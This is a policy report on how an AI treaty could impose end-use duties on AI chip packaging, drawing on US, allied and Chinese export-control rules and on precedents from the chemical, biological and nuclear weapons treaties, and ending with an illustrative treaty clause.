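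The Japanese grinder maker therefore does not have to ask whether its Chinese customer makes conventional weapons. METI can still require a licence by sending it a notice, as BIS does with is-informed letters, but the notice has to concern weapons. In a Q&A, METI (2025) interprets "military" narrowly. An ordinary car that an army uses for transport is not a military vehicle, because the term covers only vehicles designed exclusively for armed forces. By the same reasoning, a commercial AI processor would not become a weapon because an army installed it in its data centre.

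The revision has more effect on parts for Chinese toolmakers. A Japanese control chip is a specific item, so its seller has to check whether a Chinese bonder maker plans to use it for weapons or has itself developed weapons. But METI says that a part for general-purpose production equipment is not considered to be for weapons development, even if the equipment will later make weapons. By contrast, paragraph (a)(4) of §744.23 controls listed parts because they are going into chipmaking equipment.

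If the company buying the bonder has made weapons, the Japanese seller can still avoid needing a licence by establishing that the chips are clearly not for weapons. METI gives the seller a list of 20 points to consider. One example of a suspicious order is a small bakery that wants several high-performance lasers. METI looks at each legal entity separately, so a military division inside the customer counts against the customer, but a military parent company does not. BIS's suspended affiliates rule would treat many such parents differently.

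METI also publishes a list of foreign users, which grew by 87 to 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions when the revision took effect. An exporter does not need a licence to supply a listed company if the goods will clearly not be used for weapons, and METI stresses that the list is not an embargo. A listing matters for the grinder only if the concern is weapons of mass destruction. The US Entity List, by contrast, can stop a sale to a chip company whatever the goods are for.

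Before the revision, METI had no catch-all power over exports to 27 trusted countries, known as Group A. It can now require a licence by notice if it fears the goods will be sent on to a country of concern. Group A includes South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan or Singapore.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires an exporter to get a "situational licence" if it knows, or has specified reasons to suspect, that the buyer intends to use unlisted goods for weapons. Taiwan's catch-all covers unlisted goods that may be used to develop or produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. Neither rule is confined to China, and neither seems to cover sales to a civilian chip-packaging plant. CSIS also classifies both countries' end-use controls as limited to weapons of mass destruction and military applications.

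South Korea and Taiwan can also restrict chip technology by other means. South Korea has often used its industrial technology protection law to stop companies from transferring know-how to China when the transfer would harm Korean competitiveness, even if it had no link to weapons. The law could help keep the design of a thermocompression bonder in South Korea, but the government would not necessarily use it to stop the sale of a finished machine. Taiwan has rules, separate from its export controls, that limit what its citizens and companies may do for China's chip industry.

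In June 2025, Taiwan went further by adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of controlled foreign companies. Taiwanese exporters reportedly need a permit to supply them, so whether the equipment is for weapons use matters less for those two buyers. But as with the US Entity List, an unlisted packaging contractor can still buy the bonder.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main multilateral group for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on common lists, which each member puts into its own law. In 2003 they also adopted a statement on unlisted goods, reprinted in Wassenaar Arrangement (2018).

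The statement closely resembles the military part of the EU's Article 4. Members are to require a licence when they tell an exporter that unlisted goods are or may be intended for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use has to notify its government, which decides what to do. The embargo must be either a binding UN Security Council embargo, which China is not under, or a regional one that the member has to follow or has agreed to follow.

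Each member can define "military end-use" for itself. The suggested definition is use in conjunction with an item on the member's military list, which would again leave out commercial AI processors. The statement therefore does not require any member to control the packaging plant, but a member may still do so because members reserved the right to restrict exports "for other reasons of public policy".

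Adding AI chips to the statement itself would be hard because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member. CSIS says a new list entry can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. The founding document also says the group will not be directed against any state or group of states, so a common rule aimed at China would go against its terms.

In a 2014 paper on military equipment, the Wassenaar Arrangement says that a buyer's promise about end use should stay valid as long as the equipment is in service or usable. A similar promise would suit packaging tools because it would cover a bonder that a packaging house switched from car chips to AI processors years after delivery, though someone would still have to notice the change.

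### China's wider trigger

China has gone further than these US partners. Under its 2020 Export Control Law, the government can require a licence for unlisted goods if their end use might endanger China's "national security or national interests". The law leaves these terms largely undefined, according to CSIS. Beijing could probably use the law to control the export of a Chinese bonder to a civilian packaging plant in Taiwan or the United States. In October 2024, China also created an equivalent of the US Entity List.

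China imposed end-use controls on Japan in January 2026. It banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users and for military purposes, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The ban also covers any other user or use that helps strengthen Japan's military capabilities. This is much wider than METI's idea of a military vehicle, because a commercial product can strengthen an army without being designed for military use.

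The closest Chinese counterpart to the US chip rules is a rare-earth measure of October 2025. It reportedly provided for case-by-case review of licence applications when the end use was making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 or more layers, or the equipment for producing them. Chip plants use rare earths to polish wafers and in the magnets of precision motors. The rare earths themselves triggered the licence requirement, and the end use affected only how officials reviewed the application, so the measure was not a true catch-all. But it shows that Beijing, too, is willing to treat advanced chipmaking as a sensitive use in itself.

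As part of its truce with the United States, China suspended the measure in November 2025 until 10 November 2026. The United States has extended its own suspension of the affiliates rule, and China may well have extended its suspension too, but this is uncertain.

### Has any ally copied the US rule?

In 2023, a company complained to BIS that no ally had imposed similar end-use controls for semiconductors. It pointed out that both American and allied controls on unlisted goods and services were based on the 1990 initiative. But only the United States had told its citizens that helping China make advanced chips could in itself support weapons of mass destruction.

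The Bureau of Industry and Security did not dispute this and pointed to its exemption for Americans who work for allied companies. The exemption did not remove the difference between American and allied law.

The company's point still mostly holds. CSIS found in March 2025 that allied end-use controls covered only weapons and military uses, with the possible exception of the EU's rule on surveillance. Taiwan's later listing of Huawei and SMIC controls exports to named buyers, and Japan's revision extends a duty about conventional weapons. The table shows how the rules would apply to a plant that packages AI processors for civilian customers.

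| Rule | Uses covered | Destinations | What creates the duty | Is the plant covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Weapons of mass destruction; missiles; production of military goods | Any outside the EU; for military goods, mainly embargoed countries | A notice; an exporter that knows must report | No |
| Japan | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional weapons | Mainly countries outside Group A | Knowledge or a notice, depending on the item and country | No |
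| South Korea | Weapons | Not limited to China | Knowledge or suspicion | No |
| Taiwan | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; missiles | Not limited to China | A risk of such use | No |
| Wassenaar statement | Military end use | Embargoed countries | A notice; an exporter that knows must report | No |
| China, 2020 law | Threats to national security or interests, among others | Any | Knowledge or a notice | Possibly, if the goods come from China |

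An allied government that wanted to cover the plant without changing its law would have to connect the plant to weapons. BIS has made a general case for such a connection, arguing that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military work. This may persuade a government that advanced chips are dangerous, but it does not easily satisfy rules that depend on whether a particular machine will help to make weapons. The government would need evidence about the plant's customers, and the plant could respond by giving up its military work.

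A new trigger would avoid that problem, and the Netherlands could probably create one under Article 9. But when the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023, both chose lists, and Japan's covered 23 types. CSIS concludes that all the allies it surveyed can list chip equipment on their own, so the absence of controls on bonders is partly a choice.

They have good reasons to prefer lists. With a list, officials do not have to prove what a plant makes, and the same controls can apply to many countries without singling out China. METI also acknowledges that exporters are finding it harder to check end uses as more technologies become dual-use.

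But a list of finished machines leaves out much of what §744.23 covers. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the reported deal with Japan and the Netherlands would not include controls on their citizens' work in advanced Chinese plants, on named companies, or specifically on the production of chip tools in China. Even if both countries listed hybrid bonders, their companies could still sell unlisted cameras and motors to a Chinese company building its own bonders.

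## How arms treaties combine purpose-based duties with lists

Most national catch-all laws exist to stop weapons programmes, and the treaties against those weapons also have to deal with goods with both lawful and forbidden uses. No major arms treaty has worked well with purpose-based duties alone. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to relying on them alone, since it has no list of banned agents, but it also has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose and uses lists to decide what governments must declare. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts certain equipment, but its wording is so vague that suppliers had to write a list before they could apply it.

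### A ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. According to Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, it had 193 member states in December 2021, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside it. The treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), implements it.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the OPCW, treats toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", a rule known as the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so outsiders can check more than intentions. For example, a laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve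 agent, but not a tonne.

The definition covers any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, including chemicals not yet invented. Inspectors could not visit every place that holds such a chemical, because most hospitals, farms and swimming pools do. The treaty therefore has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reproduces the treaty's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

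Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their closest precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers other dangerous chemicals that industry does not make on a large scale. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that companies may produce in large commercial quantities but that have been or could be used as weapons, or are important for making more dangerous chemicals, according to OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018).

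Governments must also declare some plants that make nothing on the schedules. The thresholds are 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of a single one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Inspectors can therefore visit a pesticide plant because its equipment might be able to make nerve agents, even if nobody suspects it of doing so.

The treaty also covers a step that resembles chip packaging. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes buildings and equipment that only fill shells or containers with chemicals made elsewhere. The back-end exclusion in the US chip rules instead leaves most finishing work out of "production". The treaty's negotiators named the filling step in the text, which avoided an argument about whether it counts as production.

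### Phosgene from the factory to the customer

Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War. Chemical companies now use it to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic, and a company may produce thousands of tonnes without breaking the treaty. It is on Schedule 3, so the rules for that schedule apply at each stage:

| Stage | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| A plant makes more than 30 tonnes a year | The government declares the site to the OPCW |
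| A site makes more than 200 tonnes a year | Inspectors may visit, with at least 120 hours' notice |
| A company exports to another member state | The government includes the trade in its annual national figures |
| A company exports to a non-member | The exporter's government must obtain an end-use certificate from the recipient's government |
| Someone intends to use it as a weapon | The phosgene is now a chemical weapon, whatever the quantity |

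In the end-use certificate, the importing government names the final users and uses, states the types and quantities of chemicals, and promises that they will be used only for permitted purposes and not resold. Sellers of chip equipment also rely on end-use statements, but these usually come from the customer. A government's promise carries more weight, although it would be worth little if the government itself wanted chemical weapons.

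In the last row, the phosgene has not changed and may not have moved. Inspectors cannot observe a change of intention, so they would have to find filled shells or a quantity of phosgene inconsistent with the plastics business.

CS, a tear gas commonly used by police forces, is on no schedule. The treaty permits police use, but Article I forbids using riot control agents "as a method of warfare", in the English text published by METI. Whether a canister of CS is lawful therefore depends on whether it is used for policing or warfare. A moulding press that packages both car chips and AI processors raises a similar problem.

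### What listing changed for Novichok agents

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents reportedly developed by Soviet scientists. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not list it in its schedules at the time, but already prohibited using it for the purpose of poisoning people.

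*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes what followed. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, so they could detect it without a listing. But the organisation knew little about this group of nerve agents. Its scientific advisers had considered them in 2011, and as late as 2018 they could find nothing to verify the claims in the open literature. A second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury in June 2018, led to a woman's death.

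The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in October 2018. Russia made a rival proposal with five groups of chemicals. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* reports that one group consisted of compounds the United States had studied during the Cold War but never weaponized, so the dispute was probably about more than chemistry. The member states adopted the first proposal and most of the second in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

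The main effect was on lawful work. Suppose a government laboratory was studying a Novichok to develop an antidote. Under OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), its government now had to declare the laboratory, report past and planned work each year, accept inspections and give notice of transfers to other countries. It did not have to report work from before 7 June. A government that held a Novichok as a weapon should already have declared it on joining the treaty, because the purpose-based definition required that. Britain accused Russia of failing to declare its programme.

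Listing also helped detection, because the OPCW added data on several of the newly listed chemicals to the database its laboratories use for analysis. Without the declarations, inspectors would have had no baseline for judging whether a laboratory's work was lawful.

Kelle reports that the two newly listed families from the joint proposal include about 300 billion possible structures, even on a partial count. Yet in August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok that combined features of two of the newly listed groups but fell outside all the new entries. The general purpose criterion covered it without any amendment. BIS's limit of 3,000 vias per memory die is much easier to avoid than a definition that covers about 300 billion structures.

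### Proving who broke the ban

Neither the criterion nor the schedules settled who was responsible for the poisonings. Russia denied involvement. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used a formal procedure to ask Russia about the Navalny case. Russia replied with a long set of documents, which Kelle says did not address their concerns, and accused four European governments of misusing the treaty.

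A member state can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state. Governments have hesitated to use this power, as the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) notes, and in Syria they relied on special investigative teams instead. Kelle doubts that such an inspection would have produced more than circumstantial evidence in the Navalny case. A nerve agent is easy to carry and may be made far from the victim.

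Syria shows how much inspectors can miss even after a country joins the treaty and opens sites to them. Syria joined in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, according to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026). In August 2026, after Assad's fall, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from Syria's undeclared weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

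Inspectors successfully checked the places listed in the declarations but were much less successful at finding what the government had hidden. A treaty on AI chips would face the same difficulty with a secret packaging plant, although a plant would be harder to hide than 42 bombs because it has to obtain dies, memory and power.

### A ban without lists or inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines what it bans by purpose. Article I forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article III forbids members to transfer them to anyone or help others acquire them. This is close to a pure end-use control, since it depends on purpose and does not list specific bacteria or viruses.

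Governments still wrote lists to apply the duty to trade. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, publishes common lists of pathogens and equipment, including fermenters. A customs officer can check a shipment against such a list, but would struggle to judge it by the words "peaceful purposes" alone.

The convention has no equivalent of the OPCW and no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then violated it with a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention had given other members no dependable way to discover the programme.

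In February 2026, five European governments announced that samples from Alexei Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. Their *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (FCDO, 2026) accuses Russia of breaching both conventions, but they took their complaint only to the OPCW.

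According to the Lieber Institute's analysis, governments can consult one another voluntarily under the biological convention or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The chemical convention has investigators, and it covers epibatidine because toxins are also toxic chemicals. The convention lists few toxins, but its ban does not depend on the list.

The five governments named Russia without waiting for an international finding. They reasoned that it had the means, motive and opportunity, since Navalny was in its custody. Britain has since imposed sanctions on two Russian researchers over the toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. States can act on their own attributions under either treaty, but other states have less reason to trust such attributions than the findings of a neutral body.

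Members have found it very hard to add verification later. Years of negotiations on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A working group is now trying again, and NTI's *Risky Business* lists compliance and verification among the group's seven areas. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). In August 2026 it again adopted only a procedural report, and CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes a draft still under revision. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) says the group will complete its work in December, before a review conference in 2027.

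Schedules and inspections would probably have worked less well for biology than they do for chemicals, so the missing lists can't be blamed for all of this. Living agents multiply, so a government could keep a tiny sample and grow a large stock when it wanted one. Much of the equipment is also common in hospitals and vaccine plants. Still, the convention has gone 50 years without verification, which makes it a poor precedent for agreeing on a purpose clause first and leaving inspections for later.

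### Why nuclear suppliers needed a list

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the closest precedent for chip tools because it deals with the supply of equipment. Article III.2 covers nuclear material, as well as equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the kinds of nuclear material that can fuel a bomb. Members may supply either to a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material involved is under safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

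The supplier's government does not have to decide whether a buyer's promise of peaceful use is sincere, because inspectors will count the material afterwards. Sellers under §744.23 have no such inspectors to rely on.

The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared." A reactor's pressure vessel clearly qualifies, but a pump or valve that might suit either an enrichment plant or an ordinary factory is harder to classify. If each supplier country decided for itself, one with a narrow interpretation could sell equipment without safeguards and take business from the others.

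Supplier states began meeting in 1971, in what became the Zangger Committee, to agree on an interpretation. In 1974 they published a "trigger list", so called because exporting an item on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. The list records how the participating governments understand the phrase. It does not amend the treaty, so they have been able to revise it many times without reopening the treaty.

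American chip rules have a similar problem with "specially designed", the phrase that determines whether many parts and tools fall under a list entry. Suppliers in dozens of countries would need a common interpretation of such a phrase, and an AI treaty would have to specify who could provide it.

The trigger list also left out many dual-use goods. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought machine tools and other such goods for a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though it was a treaty member and had inspectors at its declared sites. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, adopted a separate list of dual-use goods in 1992 and added a catch-all in 2004. Nuclear exporters now have a list of specialised equipment, a list of dual-use equipment and an end-use control for everything else.

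Most packaging tools resemble the second or third group. Few companies build a moulding press especially for AI chips, and a hybrid bonder may also make camera sensors. Wording copied from Article III.2 would probably exclude the press and lead to arguments about whether it covers the bonder.

Iraq also exposed the limits of safeguards. Inspectors had concentrated on the material that governments declared, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Identifying who is responsible is easier for an enrichment plant than for a poisoning, because a government can hardly deny responsibility for a plant on its own territory. Finding the plant is usually the hard part, and the same would probably be true of chip plants.

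### A duty to have export controls

In October 2003, authorities stopped a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian company had made the parts for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Treaties at the time mainly bound governments, and the supplier groups included only some of the countries where such a network could place orders.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, and it binds all UN members. Paragraph 3 requires them to have "appropriate effective" controls on exports, transit and re-exports of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. These must include end-user controls and penalties. The resolution does not specify what a seller has to know before it needs a licence, how officials should check a buyer or how large the penalties should be.

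The resolution does not impose a common list either. Paragraph 6 recognises that national lists are useful and calls on states to develop them "when necessary". Lists still affect the scope of the duty, because it covers "related materials", which the resolution defines as goods and technology that could be used for these weapons and that relevant treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists already cover. A country with short lists could therefore argue that an unlisted pump falls outside the duty, even if the buyer plans to use it in a weapons plant.

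Implementation has been slow and uneven. A Security Council committee collects national reports and records which laws each country has, but it has no inspectors of its own and cannot punish anyone. In its 2022 comprehensive review, the committee found that states had made progress but still had gaps to fill. A country may also have a law but too few trained customs officers to enforce it.

Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after Resolution 1540. In July 2025, its trade ministry used the act's catch-all provision to start requiring permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips. A general duty to maintain export controls can therefore be useful beyond its original subject, because a government that has a licensing office and a catch-all law can quickly apply them to new goods. The resolution itself does not require states to control AI chips or packaging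 tools unless they are related to the weapons it covers.

### Where chip equipment is different

The weapons treaties prohibit purposes that few governments openly defend. Russia, for example, denied poisoning Skripal and Navalny rather than claiming a right to do so. Packaging AI processors, by contrast, is an ordinary business that governments subsidise. An AI treaty would first have to make some of this work illegitimate, and its members might still disagree about how much.

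A purpose-based test would be particularly unhelpful if the treaty limited the number of AI chips instead of banning them, because a chip over the limit could come from the same production line and go to the same kind of data centre as one under it. The nearest precedents are the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of quantities and the accounting of nuclear material, both of which rely on counting.

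Chip equipment also leaves different evidence. Laboratories could find epibatidine in samples from Navalny's body, but a moulding press bears no comparable trace of the chips it has enclosed. Taking apart a finished package can reveal how its dies were joined, though probably not which machine joined them or where. Inspectors would depend much more on production records, which a plant could falsify, and on counting the dies that enter and the packages that leave.

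The Chemical Weapons Convention has one advantage over the US rules. It makes each government responsible for what happens on its own territory, whereas the US rules require an exporter to judge a foreign customer's plans. A Chinese official can enter a packaging house in Shanghai and demand its records, which an American bonder manufacturer cannot do. This helps only if the government wants the rule to work, and China has no interest in making the present US controls work.

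A more serious problem is that treaty lists can be slow to change. BIS once revised its limits for advanced memory after only six weeks. The OPCW took more than two years to list the Novichok agents, which belong to a group of chemicals that had hardly changed since the Cold War. If an AI treaty updated its equipment list at that pace, manufacturers might switch to another stacking method before an amendment took effect.

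## Writing an end-use duty on chip packaging into an AI treaty

An end-use duty could cover a new packaging tool while treaty members were still negotiating whether to list it. AI treaty proposals have paid little attention to chipmaking tools of any kind. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. By their count, six would track chip production and three would inspect chip plants, but only two would control exports of chipmaking equipment. None of the eight combines equipment controls with plant inspections.

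### What the proposals say about packaging

One of the two is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. It defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" to include machines that test, assemble or package AI chips. The treaty can therefore cover a bonder because of what it does, although an annex would give a fuller list.

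Under the MIRI draft, members could usually sell AI chips to one another, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council. The council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips last only a few years, while a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw with the factories intact. Sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

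The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block a Japanese company from selling a bonder to a South Korean one. It would also have a lot of work, because a memory plant needs many bonders and the definition covers testers too. The council could reasonably decide on new plants and large expansions, but the treaty's technical body would be better suited to approving replacement machines.

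The draft restricts research on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips", but its definition of equipment treats fabrication and packaging as separate activities. A company developing a better hybrid bonder could argue that its research is unrestricted because packaging is not fabrication. Some companies read "fabrication" this narrowly under the 2022 US rule.

Members would have 120 days to register their large clusters of AI chips and would update the register every 90 days. The draft has no matching register of chipmaking tools, so inspectors would start without a record of the bonders that packaging companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking equipment alongside chips, which they think would strengthen controls on chip plants.

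Two earlier papers on verification discuss chip plants in general terms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists possible measures, including watching for new plants, restricting equipment, inspecting plants and verifiably shutting them down. Its example of critical equipment is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a front-end tool. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that companies document every transfer of components along the supply chain. Such records would be useful for packaging because the processor and the memory usually come from different companies.

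### Three US reporting models

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can verify end use after a sale, but do not provide a way to verify it. Some US rules partly address this by requiring companies to report what happens to the goods.

BIS's *§ 740.26 License Exception Restricted Fabrication “Facility” (RFF)* (2025) lets companies supply certain chip plants on the Entity List without applying for individual licences. It excludes the stricter equipment entries but not 3B991 or 3B992, so it can cover bonders and probers. The supplier has four reporting duties:

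- It tells BIS about the shipment 45 days in advance, including the user's address and the price.
- It reports the installation of equipment within 30 days.
- It confirms every February that the equipment is not producing advanced-node chips. This continues while the supplier services the equipment and for at least five years after the last service.
- If it learns that the plant has started to use the item for advanced-node production, it tells BIS within one business day.

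The back-end exclusion does not apply to these conditions. On a literal reading, a bonder shipped under RFF therefore may not package advanced chips.

RFF gives BIS a record of where each machine is, when it arrived and what the supplier believes it is used for. The record does not show which dies pass through the machine, so when a customer repairs its own moulding press, the yearly confirmation may be little more than the customer's word.

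Licence Exception HBM sets conditions on the export of memory rather than packaging equipment. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) allows some exports of less advanced HBM if the company designing the finished chip buys the memory directly and the exporter ships it straight to the packaging site. Distributors may not receive it. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, a US government notice to exporters, says direct shipment is meant to prevent diversion.

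The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. A site whose owner is from the United States or a partner country confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the right designer. Any other site has to return the finished packages to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks inside them. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1 per cent, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before it sends the packages on or ships more memory to either company. If it cannot, it has to report to BIS within 60 days.

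An exporter that ships 8,000 stacks for packages that hold eight each should get back 1,000 packages. If 80 stacks are missing, the discrepancy is exactly 1 per cent and raises no red flag, although 80 stacks are enough for ten more packages. But an honest packaging company could easily exceed the limit. If 2 per cent of its packages failed and it threw them away, 160 stacks would be missing. A treaty should therefore require plants to keep and declare their scrap. The MIRI draft already does something similar for finished AI chips, which count as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

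The January 2025 rule on advanced logic chips relies on the packaging company for evidence about a chip, partly because, as BIS notes, contracts can stop a foundry from analysing the customer's design files. The packaging company can see whether the package contains HBM, and it can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density typical of the manufacturing process.

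An exporter can overcome the presumption that a package is a controlled AI chip if a packaging company on BIS's approved list attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, presumably because the transistor counts of ordinary chips will keep growing. Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on their sales to chip designers that BIS has not yet approved.

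The first list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor. Applicants have to agree to on-site reviews by BIS, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025). Companies headquartered in China cannot apply, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give false information. A treaty with China as a leading member could hardly exclude Chinese packaging companies for this reason. It would need inspectors to check the information those companies gave, and Chinese officials would probably want the same checks on American companies.

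Approving companies also takes time. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline for chip designers from April to the end of December 2026, partly to give the agency time to process their applications. A treaty body that had to vet packaging plants in dozens of countries might need a long transition period.

### Building the duty

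The duty should apply to anyone who packages AI chips in a member's territory, whether or not they import anything. It should list stacking HBM, joining dies, packaging and testing as production, including trial runs of these steps. It should also say that these steps count even if they leave a chip's technology level unchanged, which would settle most of the arguments that the back-end exclusion has caused.

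The treaty then has to distinguish AI chips from other chips. A limit on computing performance would best fit the treaty's purpose, but a packaging company usually can't measure performance from the outside. The features in the January 2025 rule are easier to check. The treaty could count a package as an AI chip if it contained HBM or at least 30 billion transistors, unless its producer proved otherwise. This test might also cover some large processors for ordinary computers, and might one day cover phone chips if phone makers start using stacked memory.

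An independent laboratory could deal with these cases by testing one sample of each model. The January 2026 rule is a precedent, since it requires independent testing in the United States to verify the performance of certain AI chips bound for China (BIS, 2026).

A public register of declared sites would give companies the list of plants they have been asking BIS for. A supplier of specialised tools would only have to check the delivery address against the register. Sites that hold specialised packaging tools should have to declare themselves, even if they use the tools only for car chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly covers some plants that make no listed chemicals.

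Suppliers of ordinary goods would still need a knowledge standard. "Knows or has reason to know" seems better than actual knowledge alone, which would encourage companies to ignore evidence. For example, BIS found that the design-software company Cadence had reason to know that a Chinese customer was an alias of a military university on the Entity List. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million in that case. A stricter standard, such as liability for every mistake, would probably make companies refuse to supply ordinary packaging plants.

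Inspectors would need to visit undeclared sites as well. Under the MIRI draft, a country has 24 hours to admit inspectors after the executive council approves a challenge inspection. In the meantime, other members can watch the site and search people leaving it. Twenty-four hours is probably too little time to remove a line of bonders, though someone might hide a small box of dies.

The larger problem is that the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The draft also limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the number. Data centres and research sites would share that allowance, so few inspections might be left for packaging plants.

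Members will sometimes disagree about whether a new process counts as packaging. Under the MIRI draft, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to explain. That is much faster than the seven months the US Commerce Department took to issue one advisory opinion on chips, but the draft sets no deadline for a final decision. The head of the treaty's technical body can make urgent changes that last 30 days without the council's approval, but only to the limits on training, chip clusters and research. Extending this power to the equipment list would be sensible.

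### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any treaty or proposal. It assumes the treaty has a technical body and an executive council like those in the MIRI draft.

1. Producing AI chips includes stacking high-bandwidth memory, joining dies to each other or to an interposer, packaging and testing. These steps count at trial or commercial scale, whether or not they change the technology level of any die.
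2. A package counts as an AI chip if it contains high-bandwidth memory or if its logic dies have 30 billion or more transistors in total, unless an approved laboratory finds that the model's performance is below the limit in Annex A.
3. Each Party shall prevent the production of AI chips in its territory except at sites it has declared. It shall also declare every site that holds equipment listed in Annex B.
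4. Suppliers may deliver or service Annex B equipment only at declared sites. They may not supply any other goods or services to an undeclared site if they know, or have reason to know, that the site will use them to produce AI chips.
5. Suppliers shall give 45 days' notice of each delivery of Annex B equipment. Site operators shall report within 30 days when they install, build, move or dispose of such equipment. Every quarter, producers of AI chips and their components shall account for all processor dies, memory stacks, finished AI chips and scrap.
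6. Inspectors may check these accounts at any declared site. At a Party's request, they may visit an undeclared site unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against the visit.
7. If Parties disagree about whether this clause covers a step or an item, the Technical Body shall decide within 30 days. Until then, the operator shall report the step as covered and may not expand it.

Annex B should list only via etchers, hybrid bonders, and thermocompression bonders accurate enough to stack HBM. Only the last sentence of paragraph 4 would cover suppliers of reflow ovens and moulding presses.

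### Three designs and four tests

A treaty could instead rely on an item list alone. In the strongest version, members would list packaging tools by function, without performance thresholds that manufacturers could design around. They would register every listed tool by serial number, including domestically made ones, and license every sale. Customs officers would know what to look for, and no one would have to prove what a buyer intended.

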